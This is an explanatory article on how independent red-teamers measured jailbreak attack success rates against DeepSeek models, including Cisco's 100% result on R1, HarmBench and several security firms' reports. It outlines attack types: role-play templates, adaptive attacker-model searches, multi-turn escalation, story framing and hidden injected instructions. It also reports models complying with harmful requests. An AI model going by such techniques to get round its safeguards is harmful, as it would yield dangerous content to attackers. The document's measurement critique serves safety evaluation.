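# Jailbreak attack success rates on DeepSeek models in independent red-teaming reports

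## What an attack success rate measures and which DeepSeek models were tested

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It develops large language models, which are programs that generate text in reply to a user's messages, and publishes the trained parameters ("weights") of many of them, so anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Like other developers, DeepSeek trains its models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model answer a request that its safety training should make it refuse.

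Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures. Since January 2025, security firms, government evaluators and academic groups have red-teamed DeepSeek's models and published the results, usually as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. One of the earliest of these figures, and probably the most quoted, is the 100% that the networking company Cisco reported for DeepSeek's R1 model. The rate depends on the design of the test as well as on the model, so two competent testers can report very different rates for the same model.

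### The parts of a test

A tester needs a set of harmful requests, an attack, a target model with its settings, and a judge that decides whether the attack worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put the procedure into notation that makes the order of the steps clear. The tester starts from a plain harmful request P. The attack τ turns it into a new text, τ(P), for example by adding a suffix or encoding the words. The target model L, running under settings φ, receives that text and produces an answer. The judge J compares the answer with the original request and returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Over n requests,

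ASR = (1/n) × Σ J( L(τ(Pᵢ); φ); Pᵢ )

which is just successes divided by requests. If 30 of 100 requests end in a harmful answer, the ASR is 30%.

Some testers take their requests from a public collection and others write their own. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses questions that the company's researchers wrote in Chinese, 20 for each of 28 kinds of harm, and then translated into English, for a total of 1,120 across the two languages. The quality of the set affects the ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering that request breaks no provider's rules on any reasonable reading, yet the answer counts as a successful attack in the ASR.

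The settings include the system prompt (standing instructions from the deployer that come before the user's first message), the maximum length of an answer, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. At temperature zero, a model should give nearly the same answer each time, so repeating a request adds little. At higher temperatures, a request that fails once may succeed on the next try. For DeepSeek's reasoning models, testers also choose whether to score the chain of thought that the model writes before its final answer, since a harmful passage can appear in either. DeepSeek's researchers scored R1 both with the chain of thought hidden and with it included.

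The judge may be a person, a rule or a second language model. Early rules searched the answer for stock refusal phrases and were often wrong. Most testers now use a language model, but these judges also make mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports very different ASRs for the same answers depending on the judge.

### Direct requests and kinds of attack

The simplest test uses no jailbreak. The tester makes each harmful request directly and counts how many the model answers. This direct-request rate is the baseline for measuring what an attack adds. Suppose two models both reach 80% under attack, but one answers 5% of the same requests when asked directly and the other answers 60%. The attack added 75 percentage points to the rate of the first model but only 20 to that of the second, which had much less safety training to overcome. A report that gives only the 80% figure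 omits this difference.

A single-turn attack consists of one message, while a multi-turn attack spreads over a conversation, in which the attacker may begin with harmless questions and gradually move towards the harmful one. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), Luo and Han study only single-turn attacks, reasoning that techniques that work in a single turn are also available to an attacker who faces fewer limits. But techniques that work over several messages may not work in one, so a low single-turn rate is weak evidence of how a model will behave over a long conversation.

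Attacks also differ in whether they respond to the target. In a static attack, the tester applies the same fixed text to every request. DeepSeek's own jailbreak test of R1 used static attacks. Its researchers collected 2,232 jailbreak templates and combined them at random with questions from their safety set. In an adaptive attack, the tester, or more often a second language model, uses the target's answers to revise the next attempt. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes several automated versions in which one model proposes attacks, another scores the results, and the weaker lines of attack are discarded.

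An adaptive attack does not have to be multi-turn. The attacking model can send each revised prompt as the first message of a new conversation, so the target's context does not include the earlier failed attempts. A multi-turn attack can also follow a fixed script.

Static attacks need few resources and are easy for another tester to repeat, but they become less effective over time. Luo and Han found that well-known templates, which ask the model to play a character without rules, succeeded less often than plain requests against two strong commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They think modern safety training probably covers those characters. A low success rate for old templates may therefore mean only that the developer had seen them. Adaptive attacks are harder to prepare for in this way, but their results depend on how good the attacking model is and how many tries it gets.

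### Counting by request and by attempt

ASR, defined as successes divided by requests, is clear when the tester tries each request once. Many testers try each request several times, and the rate can then be calculated in two natural ways.

In a hypothetical test, a model receives ten harmful requests, with five attempts at each, for 50 attempts in all. It answers one request harmfully every time, answers three others harmfully only once each, and refuses the remaining six every time.

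| Requests | Harmful answers to each, in 5 attempts | Successful attempts | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total: 10 | | 8 of 50 (16%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Counted per attempt, the ASR is 16%. Counted per request, it is 40%, from the same model and the same 50 answers. In Luo and Han's notation, where D is the set of requests, N the number of attempts at each, and I equals 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, the two measures are

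ASR per attempt = Σ I / (|D| × N)

ASR per request = Σ max(I) / |D|

The first sum adds up the results of every attempt. The second adds up only the best result for each request. A third variant takes the best result across different attacks, so a request counts as broken if any one of, say, six techniques succeeds.

Both figures in the table are correct. The 16% is the expected success rate for a single try at a randomly chosen request, while the 40% is closer to what an attacker could get with five tries. The per-request figure can only stay the same or rise with more tries, so it means little unless the tester reports how many were made. Chouldechova and colleagues add that the term "attack success rate" is misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, while published rates often give the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded. They also found that papers often leave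 the definition ambiguous.

### HarmBench

Several testers of DeepSeek models, including DeepSeek itself, have used HarmBench, a public benchmark from February 2024. Its makers came from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of California, Berkeley, and Microsoft. They built it because earlier papers on automated attacks had used at least nine different evaluation set-ups, so nobody could rank the methods.

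Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, collected 510 harmful behaviours. Of these, 110 involve an image, which leaves the 400 text behaviours that matter for testing a text model. To write them, the team condensed the usage policies of four AI companies into a summary and then composed requests by hand that would break laws or widely held norms. They removed or altered requests that many people might make for innocent reasons. The behaviours fall into seven categories:

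- cybercrime and unauthorised intrusion
- chemical and biological weapons and drugs
- copyright violations
- misinformation and disinformation
- harassment and bullying
- illegal activities
- general harm

The 400 text behaviours are also classified by the type of request: 200 are short and self-contained, 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 100 come with a passage of background that the model has to use. The team added the last group partly because a search engine can already satisfy many harmful requests. When one team member spent ten minutes searching for each of 20 sampled behaviours, the searches found the requested material for none of the HarmBench behaviours with background, but for half of a sample from AdvBench, an older set. The short HarmBench requests did not have to pass any such test, so some of them may ask for material that is easy to find.

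HarmBench uses a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, which Mazeika and colleagues trained for the task, to judge answers to all requests except those about copyright. An attack counts as a success if the tested model did what the request asked or clearly tried to, so malicious code counts even if it doesn't run. This rule is meant to separate a model's willingness from its ability, so a HarmBench ASR measures how often a model complies, not how dangerous its answers are. Copyright requests have a stricter judge, a program that checks whether the answer contains the protected text.

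The team also fixed answer length at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), after finding that changing the length alone could shift the ASR by up to 30% under the older phrase-matching judges.

Testers who use HarmBench can sample its requests, leave out the copyright ones, or change the judge, so two HarmBench results for the same model can be based on different requests and different standards of success. DeepSeek's researchers, for example, scored the answers with OpenAI's GPT-4o because they considered the Llama 2 classifier unreliable.

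### Bare weights and the guarded service

Outside testers can reach a closed model such as GPT-4o only through its developer's service, so they also test any filters the developer has placed around it. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so testers can download the parameters and run the model alone, protected only by the refusals DeepSeek trained into it. They can also use DeepSeek's own service, where the company can add guardrails, which are filters that screen the model's inputs or outputs.

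*DeepSeek-R1* describes R1's guardrails, which DeepSeek calls a risk control system. After each round of conversation, the system compares the user's message with a list of keywords common in safety and ethics cases. If there is a match, it sends the message and R1's answer to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, which assesses them against eleven safety standards listed in its instructions. The system uses this assessment to decide whether to retract the answer. The downloaded weights don't include the system, and the researchers recommend that developers who deploy R1 build a similar one.

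A tester therefore has to say which form of the model was tested. DeepSeek's researchers report results for R1 with and without risk control, and count an automatic refusal by the system as a safe response. They note that their figures for other companies' models cover the model and its filters together, so comparing R1 without risk control to GPT-4o means comparing an unfiltered model to a filtered one.

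The guarded rate is relevant to someone using DeepSeek's app. For assessing the risk of deliberate misuse, the bare rate seems to matter more, because a person who wants harmful answers and can run the weights has no reason to keep the filters. Someone with the weights can also use attacks that rely on the model's internal calculations, which an outsider using a service cannot see.

In practice the two forms are not sharply distinct. Developers can pay to use DeepSeek's models through its API, an interface for other companies' software, which may not have the same guardrails as the app. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), on 13 November 2026 the company made the app's safety review available to developers using its Flash model. The setting is off by default, but DeepSeek advises anyone serving the public to switch it on. An API test without it is probably closer to a test of the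 bare model, though other filters may still apply. Developers can also reach the models through independent hosts, which can add their own filters or none. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026), for example, is the chip company's page for a version of V4 Pro that developers can call through NVIDIA's interface.

### The DeepSeek releases

The table lists the models that appear most often in the published tests. The dates and changes come from DeepSeek's change log, its release announcements and the R1 paper.

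| Model | Release date | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | Replaced V2.5 as the general chat model; it answers without a separate reasoning stage |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | Reasoning model built on the same base as V3, with extensive reinforcement learning (training by reward) |
| Distilled R1 models | 20 January 2025 | Six smaller Qwen and Llama models, further trained on R1's outputs |
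| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Better mathematics, science and coding, fewer invented facts, and support for calling outside tools |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | One model with a thinking and a non-thinking mode; stronger at using tools |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Successor to the experimental V3.2-Exp; DeepSeek's first model to build reasoning into tool use |
| V4 Pro (0424) | 24 April 2026 | Preview of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that accepts inputs of up to a million tokens |
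| V4 Pro (0813) | 13 August 2026 | General release; better at long tasks with tools, with three levels of reasoning effort |
| V4.1 Flash-1017 | 17 October 2026 | Update to September's V4.1 Flash, with higher benchmark scores and shorter outputs |

The distilled models are easy to confuse with R1. A distilled model is a smaller model trained on the outputs of a larger one. DeepSeek trained existing models from Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Llama) on 800,000 samples generated with R1. R1 itself also went through reinforcement learning with a safety reward, based on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe". The distilled models had no reinforcement learning stage, so their refusals must come from the original Qwen or Llama model and from what they learned from the samples. A jailbreak rate for "R1-Distill-Llama-8B" is therefore poor evidence about R1.

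The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports that V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, about a third of V4 Pro's total. DeepSeek describes it as the smallest member of a new family. A difference in ASR between the two models could therefore come from size or design as much as from safety training. DeepSeek had planned to retire V4 Pro but kept it available through its API after 14 September 2026, citing demand from users.

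The names that developers use to call a model can also refer to different versions over time. "deepseek-chat" pointed to V3 in December 2024, to V3.1 the following August and to V3.2 in December 2025. "deepseek-v4-pro" stayed the same when the August version replaced the April preview. If a test report gives only one of these names, readers also need a date to tell which model was tested.

DeepSeek's change log entries for the models in the table cover reasoning, coding, tool use, speed and price, and none mentions refusals or resistance to jailbreaks. A newer model might still be harder to jailbreak, but the log gives no particular reason to expect it.

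## Cisco's January 2025 test of R1

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Cisco published a blog post on how well the model resisted jailbreaks. Researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, an AI security firm that Cisco had bought in 2024, reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. They ran the same attack on five models from American companies, and two of those did nearly as badly.

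### How the test worked

The team took a random sample of 50 requests from HarmBench, the public set of 400 harmful behaviours. For each request, an algorithm searched for a wording that the target model would answer. Cisco reported setting the temperature to zero to make the results repeatable, but the researchers could not do this for OpenAI's o1, so its answers could vary from run to run. Software checked the answers for refusals, and people verified the jailbreaks. Cisco put the total cost at less than $50.

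Cisco defined the ASR as the percentage of behaviours for which the search found a jailbreak, so R1 may still have refused many of the individual messages sent during the search.

Cisco's description of its sample is slightly inconsistent. The 50 requests supposedly came from the whole of HarmBench, which has seven categories of harm, but Cisco wrote that they covered six. Cisco named cybercrime, misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. The Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek says Xi Jinping is a dictator* (2025), a blog post from a policy research group, adds harassment and chemical and biological weapons. The missing category is therefore probably copyright. But copyright requests make up 100 of HarmBench's 400, and fewer than one in a million random draws of 50 would miss them all, so the team probably sampled only from the other 300 requests, or from some part of them.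 If so, the result doesn't cover copyright, and a tester who uses all 400 requests is measuring something slightly different.

### Results for the six models

Cisco published the rates as a chart. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists the six models. The table shows Cisco's rates beside those in the team's later paper, *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi et al., 2025), published at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The intervals are calculated from Cisco's rates.

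| Model | Developer | Cisco's test | Exact 95% interval | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 100% (50 of 50) | 93% to 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% (48 of 50) | 86% to 99.5% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86% (43 of 50) | 73% to 94% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | between 36% and 96% | – | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% (18 of 50) | 23% to 51% | 36% |
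| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% (13 of 50) | 15% to 40% | 56% |

SecurityWeek gives only a range for Gemini. Cisco's rate for Gemini was probably 64%, since the rates for R1, Llama, GPT-4o and Claude are the same in both columns.

Cisco gave a 26% success rate for o1-preview, but the later conference paper gives 56%. The team may have improved the attack in the meantime or allowed it more tries. Sabbaghi and colleagues tried nine attacks on o1-preview, including two older methods, with success rates from 6% to 56%, so the 26% depends heavily on which attack the team used. With the later figure, the gap between R1 and o1-preview shrinks from 74 percentage points to 44.

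Cisco also published a breakdown by category of harm. It adds nothing for R1, which failed on all 50 requests and therefore on every request in each category. For the other models, the samples are very small. The 50 requests are split across six categories, about eight in each on average, and even eight successful attacks out of eight would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%.

### What 50 requests can show

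The team drew its 50 requests from a larger pool, and the rate that matters is the same attack's success rate over that whole pool, called the true rate here. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the observed result. In the "exact" version used here, the lower limit is the true rate that would give a 2.5% chance of a result at least as high as the one observed, and the upper limit is the true rate that would give a 2.5% chance of one at least as low.

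For R1 the calculation is short. If the true rate is p, the chance of 50 successes in 50 is p⁵⁰. Setting that equal to 0.025 gives

p = 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.929

so the interval runs from about 93% to 100%. The result is compatible with a model that would hold out on as many as one request in fourteen.

Llama's interval, from about 86% to 99.5%, covers most of the same range. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is real, so a direct comparison is also useful. Llama refused two requests and R1 refused none. If the models were equally vulnerable, each refusal would be as likely to come from R1 as from Llama, and both would come from the same model half the time. The result is therefore hardly evidence that R1 was worse than Llama.

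The evidence against R1 is stronger in the comparison with GPT-4o, which refused seven times. If the models were equally vulnerable, all seven refusals would come from the same model only about 1.6% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁷). The test therefore provides fair evidence that R1 was easier to break than GPT-4o with this attack, although their intervals just overlap. However, another version of the attack in the conference paper broke GPT-4o on 94% of requests, and Sabbaghi and colleagues report R1's rate only for the version that broke GPT-4o on 86%.

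The gap in attack success rates between R1 and both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview is far too large to be due to chance. This holds even with o1-preview at 56%, where the confidence interval is about 41% to 70%.

The team would have needed about 150 requests, three times as many as it used, to separate a model with a 100% attack success rate from one at 96%. A model with a true rate of 96% should refuse about six of the 150. If the two models were equally vulnerable, six refusals from one and none from the other would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. HarmBench has enough requests for this, and the larger test would also have been cheap, since the whole assessment cost less than $50.

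These intervals account only for chance in which requests were selected, not for errors in judging the answers. If the reviewers had wrongly counted one of R1's 50 answers as a jailbreak, the correct rate would be 98%, and the lower limit of its interval would drop to about 89%.

### What Cisco left out

Cisco did not state how many wordings the algorithm could try on each request. The standard setting in the conference paper allows 240 messages to the target model per request. If the same limit applied to R1, a model that answered only the 240th wording of each request would have scored 100%, the same as a model that answered the first. Sabbaghi and colleagues report that their method needed an average of 48 messages per success against five smaller models. Cisco gave no such average for R1, though it would have been useful because two models with nearly the same ASR can differ a good deal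 in how much work it takes to break them.

Cisco also didn't report how often R1 answered the 50 requests when asked directly, so a reader can't tell whether the algorithm overcame R1's safety training or whether R1 would have answered many of them anyway.

Cisco presumably tested the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters, rather than one of the much smaller distilled models that DeepSeek had released under the same name. Cisco did not specify whether the team ran the weights itself, called DeepSeek's service or used another host, and it did not mention a system prompt. It is therefore unclear whether any of DeepSeek's own filters were active.

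Cisco counted an "affirmative answer" as a success, but its post didn't describe any of the answers. Commenters asked for a few harmless examples, and one asked whether R1's answers to illegal questions were correct. The 100% success rate doesn't show whether they were, because many of the answers could have been wrong or useless and still counted as successes.

### The suggestion that cheap training weakened safety

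DeepSeek had reportedly trained R1 for about $6 million. To explain the result, Cisco suggested that R1's cost-efficient training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". It listed these methods as reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation and distillation. Later in the post, Cisco stated without qualification that the small budget had reduced R1's safety and security.

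The test could not support this claim because it had no control. Testing whether a training method weakens refusals requires two models that differ in that method and little else. The nearest available pair was R1 and V3, which share a base, but Cisco did not test V3. The next section covers results from testers who did. Cisco's six models came from five developers and differed in size, training data, safety training and filters, any of which could explain the ranking.

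Cisco's own results fit the explanation badly. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train o1-preview to reason in a chain of thought, but o1-preview had the lowest attack success rate of the six models. Llama 3.1 405B is not a reasoning model, and Meta trained it on a far larger budget, but its rate was almost the same as R1's. The explanation also lists distillation, which Cisco itself said DeepSeek used to make smaller models from the large one. That step came after R1's own training, so it could not have weakened R1.

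One commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek put less work into safety than OpenAI or Anthropic did, and asked how confident Cisco was in its own explanation. If the commenter is right, cheap training need not conflict with safety, since a developer could keep the same methods and add more refusal training. Cisco's test does not establish this either, but the commenter's explanation fits the six results at least as well as Cisco's. In the conference paper, Sabbaghi and colleagues repeat that R1 lacks robust guardrails but leave out the suggestion about training costs.

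### Objections to the headline, and what can be said for Cisco

One reader commented under the post that, on Cisco's own chart, Llama and GPT-4o had not done much better than R1. Cisco had written that R1 contrasted "starkly" with other leading models, which showed "at least partial resistance", but Llama blocked only two of the 50 requests. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), which appeared three days after Cisco's post, found that guardrails were easy to remove from R1, other open-weight models and three closed models that customers can fine-tune: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku.

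In Cisco's test, however, the same kind of search failed on most requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. In the conference paper, the same attack succeeded on only 2% of requests to Cygnet, a Llama variant with a strict safety filter. Much stronger protection than R1's was therefore possible at the time, so Cisco was right to treat the result as a weakness in R1 and not just as a sign of a powerful attack.

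Another commenter objected that R1 was an open-source research model, not one intended for commercial deployment. DeepSeek had left whoever deployed the downloaded model to add filters. Cisco credited o1's better result to its guardrails, so it may have compared a commercial product that included filters with a model that had none. Llama is a fairer comparison because it is also open-weight and, at least in the conference paper, the team ran it without Llama Guard, Meta's separate filter. But the test found no reliable difference between Llama and R1.

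This objection is stronger against the ranking than against the test of R1, because a company that plans to deploy an open model needs to know how the model behaves alone before it can decide which safeguards to add. Cloud platforms were already starting to offer R1, which Cisco's chief product officer, Jeetu Patel, argued made safety and security more important, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. Another Cisco executive, DJ Sampath, told Wired that jailbreaks increase a company's liability and business risk once it builds such models into important systems, as Tangermann reported in *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found*.

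Cisco also sells a service, AI Defense, that tests models with a similar method, and it ends the post's summary by stressing that companies using AI need third-party guardrails. A score of 100% against the most talked-about model of the month was good advertising. That is a reason to be wary of Cisco's framing, including the stark contrast and the speculation about training, but a weaker reason to doubt the count of 50. University researchers took part, people checked the jailbreaks, and the team later included the method and the R1 figure in a conference paper, where other researchers could examine them.

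An independent repeat of the test would be better evidence. In February 2025, a researcher at the Internet Governance Project set out to validate Cisco's findings independently, but designed a new experiment instead of repeating Cisco's. Such an experiment can show that R1 is easy to jailbreak, but it can't confirm the 100% rate, which is specific to the algorithm, sample of requests and limit on tries that Cisco used.

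Some commenters rejected the premise of the test. They argued that a model that answers everything is better because it is less censored, and that it poses no danger to the person running it. This is mainly a disagreement about what models should refuse, and it doesn't affect Cisco's results. It does show why "security" is an awkward word for what Cisco measured, since the test concerned harm that people might do with R1's answers and did not examine whether R1 was safe for its users' data or computers.

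Cisco's January 2025 post gave each model one overall ASR from one attack. Conley and Chang (2026) are more cautious in *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco's later report on closed models, where they argue that a single-turn ASR alone may not be enough to guide decisions about safety. The closed models ranked differently when they also tested them over several turns.

### How the press reported the figure

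Most reports led with R1's 100% attack success rate but differed in how much of the comparison with other models they included. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an 'F' in Safety From Researchers* called R1 the least secure mainstream model to undergo this kind of test, but also gave Llama's 96% rate. Tangermann, writing for Futurism, reported that R1 blocked none of the 50 prompts and that Llama did almost as badly. CX Today's *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its Safety and Security* has a harsher headline than either, but said R1 was not considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*, compared R1 only with o1-preview, the model whose result differed most from R1's.

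Several reports also changed the meaning of the figure. Dyos described the test as 50 common jailbreak prompts, SecurityWeek reported that every jailbreak attempt against R1 had worked, and Gizmodo wrote of 50 attempts. All three turned a success rate per request into something like a success rate per attempt, which makes it look as if R1 complied with the first well-known jailbreak tried. Cisco made this mistake easy by writing that R1 had "failed to block a single harmful prompt", using "prompt" for the original request without distinguishing it from the many wordings the algorithm may have tried.

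Some coverage also made plainer errors. TechRadar's *DeepSeek 'incredibly vulnerable' to attacks, research claims* attributed GPT-4o's 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", which does not exist. Wccftech's *DeepSeek Lacks Filters When Recommending Questionable Tutorials* credited the 50 tests to Adversa, a different security firm that had also jailbroken R1. Capacity Media wrote that rival models' guardrails had blocked the malicious prompts, although Llama had failed to block 48 of the 50. It also presented the training-budget explanation as Cisco's argument but left out the "may".

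By March, Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* (2025) had repeated R1's 100% attack success rate without giving the rates for Llama or GPT-4o. It called Cisco's test an audit. The article was about a perfect score that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had earned from a different tester, Holistic AI.

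## Other tests of R1 and V3 in 2025

In the first half of 2025, Cisco reported a 100% attack success rate for R1, and other security companies published failure rates from under 7% to 93% for models they called DeepSeek. Some of those models were neither R1 nor V3, and some of the tests did not involve jailbreaks. DeepSeek later published its own jailbreak test, and several research groups tested R1 and V3 side by side. The side-by-side tests are the best evidence on whether training R1 to reason made it easier to jailbreak, a question that Cisco raised but did not test.

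### Results from security companies

All of these companies sell products for testing or protecting AI systems, so bad results for DeepSeek also helped their marketing. Bachwani's *DeepSeek Failed Over Half of the Jailbreak Tests by Qualys TotalAI* (2025) presents a security platform that Qualys had just launched. Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* recommends products and security assessments from Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks. Enkrypt AI's *Red Teaming Report* (2025) advertises a platform that detects and removes threats to AI systems. Promptfoo, which published *DeepSeek R1 Security Report* (2025), makes an open-source red-teaming tool, and Lakera, which published *DeepSeek-V3 Risk Report* (2025), sells security software for AI applications.

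| Tester | Model | Attempts | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachwani, for Qualys | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 885 jailbreak attacks and 891 plain questions | A judge model marked the answer as vulnerable | 58% of attacks, 61% of plain questions |
| Unit 42 | A large distilled model, not named | At least seven scenarios, no count of attempts | The model supplied restricted material | No rate |
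| Enkrypt AI | R1 | Not given | Different for each of five tests | 6.68% to 83% |
| Promptfoo | R1 | Over 1,600, in 39 categories | The answer failed that category's check | 46.5% on average |
| Lakera | V3 | Not given | The attacker overrode the application's instructions | Risk score of 89.46 out of 100 |

Qualys tested only a small distilled model built on Llama, although it introduced its post as an analysis of DeepSeek's "flagship reasoning model". The 58% figure is therefore not a result for R1, though it may be fair for the distilled model, which many companies could run on their own hardware.

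Unit 42 also tested a distilled model, so its results may not apply to the R1 that DeepSeek hosts, although it wrote that it had "no reason to believe the web-hosted versions would respond differently". The hosted R1 is a much larger model and had a stage of safety training that the distilled models did not get. DeepSeek's service can also screen answers before the user keeps them, which made a very large difference in the company's own test. Unit 42's three multi-turn techniques might get past this screening more often than single messages do, but Unit 42 did not try them on the hosted service.

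PointGuard AI, formerly AppSOC, tested "a version of" R1 and warned in its *PointGuard Labs Report* that the results do not necessarily reflect other versions, though it thought they probably had the same weaknesses. The failure rates it reported were among the highest that any firm published. According to HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws*, the model failed 91% of the jailbreak tests and 93% of the tests for writing malware.

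The companies also defined failure differently. In Qualys's test, the small model failed slightly more often on plain questions (61%) than under attack (58%), probably because the two tests used different questions. The plain ones covered 16 categories, including factual mistakes, legal information and encouraging users to rely too much on AI, which a model can fail without answering any harmful request. Readers therefore can't use the 61% as a baseline to tell how much the jailbreaks added to the failure rate. Qualys spread its 885 attacks over 18 types, about 49 each. Most of these were fixed texts that ask the model to play an unrestricted character, and Bachwani gives no separate rate for each type.

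Unit 42 reported "high bypass/jailbreak rates" but gave no figures. It showed the model it tested refusing a plain request for a phishing email and later writing one under attack, so the attack clearly made a difference in that case. A handful of successful conversations proves that a technique can work, but is weak evidence of how often it does.

Enkrypt AI ran five tests on R1 and rated the risk as high in all of them:

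- 83% of its attempts to get biased output succeeded
- 78% for insecure code
- 45% for harmful content
- 13% for chemical, biological and cybersecurity material
- 6.68% for toxic language

Of Enkrypt AI's tests of R1, only the harmful-content test is clearly a jailbreak test. The company put each request inside a story or used a prompt that changed in response to R1's answers. The published sample, though, is a blog post about terrorist recruitment tactics with a title about helping to counter them. The insecure-code sample is a program that stays in memory after it finishes, which is a standard technique from the 1980s and not malware in itself. The chemical weapons sample explains how mustard gas reacts with DNA, not how to make it, but an Enkrypt AI press release called this "a clear biosecurity threat". The company published one sample for each test and no count of attempts, so readers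 can't tell whether the other successes were more serious.

The press release led with the claim that R1 was 11 times more likely than OpenAI's o1 to produce harmful content. Dividing R1's 45% by 11 gives about 4% for o1. The multiple is very sensitive to small changes in a rate that low, and would have been 15 if o1's rate were 3%, or nine if it were 5%. The same arithmetic gives about 18% for GPT-4o. On bias, where R1 had its worst result, Enkrypt AI found it similar to both OpenAI models. An academic comparison, *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as o3-mini. It also reported that many of o3-mini's doubtful answers were borderline, while R1's unsafe answers were more clearly unsafe and often more detailed. These findings give some support to Enkrypt AI's ranking, but not to its exact figures.

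Lakera tested whether V3 could be made to abandon an assigned role, such as answering customers of a financial company. Writing a haiku about chemistry counted as a failure, just as giving a recipe for explosives would, so a model could refuse every request in HarmBench and still score very badly. V3 scored 100 in two categories of attack where the hostile instructions are hidden in material the model processes, and between 75 and 89.4 in the other three. Lakera describes the overall score of 89.46 as a weighted average, but it equals the plain average of the five scores. The score is useful to someone building an application on V3, but it is not an ASR for harmful requests.

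### Promptfoo's repeat of its test on R1-0528

Promptfoo's average for R1 combines results from 39 categories, some of which are not jailbreaks. R1 failed every probe that used a set of published jailbreak prompts, but only 6.7% of those that tried to get it to make unauthorised commitments on a company's behalf. Each category counts equally, so the average depends heavily on which categories Promptfoo chose.

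Every category's pass rate is a multiple of 1/45, which suggests 45 probes in each, or 1,755 in all. With 45 probes, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. In an earlier scan by the same company, R1 failed 57% of the probes about weapons and 62% of those about methamphetamine (Sauter, *What are the Security Risks of Deploying DeepSeek-R1?*). In the March report, it failed 44% and 76%. Chance alone could produce differences of about this size, so the categories are too small to rank.

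Promptfoo is the only company covered here that tested two releases in the same way. In its *DeepSeek R1 (May 28th Update) Security Report* (2025), the average failure rate rose from 46.5% for R1 to 59.6% for R1-0528. That is about 230 more failures on 1,755 probes, far more than chance would explain. The average is steadier than the rates for individual categories, which rose from 33% to 93% for violent crime and from 29% to 76% for self-harm, but fell from 73% to 33% for religious bias.

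This is moderate evidence that DeepSeek's first update of R1 made it less safe. Promptfoo uses language models to write its probes, so the May run may have used different and harder ones. The pages also contain careless mistakes. The R1 report gives the model's release date as March 2024, ten months too early, and the later report quotes a "Dr. Jane Doe, Chief AI Officer at DeepSeek", evidently a leftover placeholder. Neither mistake affects the counts, which agree with the averages, but they suggest that the pages weren't checked closely.

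### Distilled models on HarmBench

Wu and colleagues compared five distilled DeepSeek models, from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, with four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They tested distilled models more systematically than Qualys or Unit 42 did. They tested neither R1 nor V3, although their abstract refers to the "DeepSeek model family". The abstract also refers to 510 harmful behaviours, but the direct-request rates for the DeepSeek models are multiples of 1/320, so that test probably used 320 requests.

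The DeepSeek models answered 34% to 42% of the requests when asked directly, and the GPT models answered 10% to 34%. Several attacks succeeded less often than direct requests. One that relies on persuasion succeeded on 16% to 21% of requests to the DeepSeek models, about half the direct rate. This can happen because HarmBench's judge compares the answer with the original request. If the attack rewords a request into something milder, the model may answer the milder version, which the judge counts as a failure.

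The most effective attack on most of the models used a second language model to run an adaptive search. Compared with plain requests, it raised the attack success rate from 40% to 53% for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 10% to 58% for GPT-4 Turbo.

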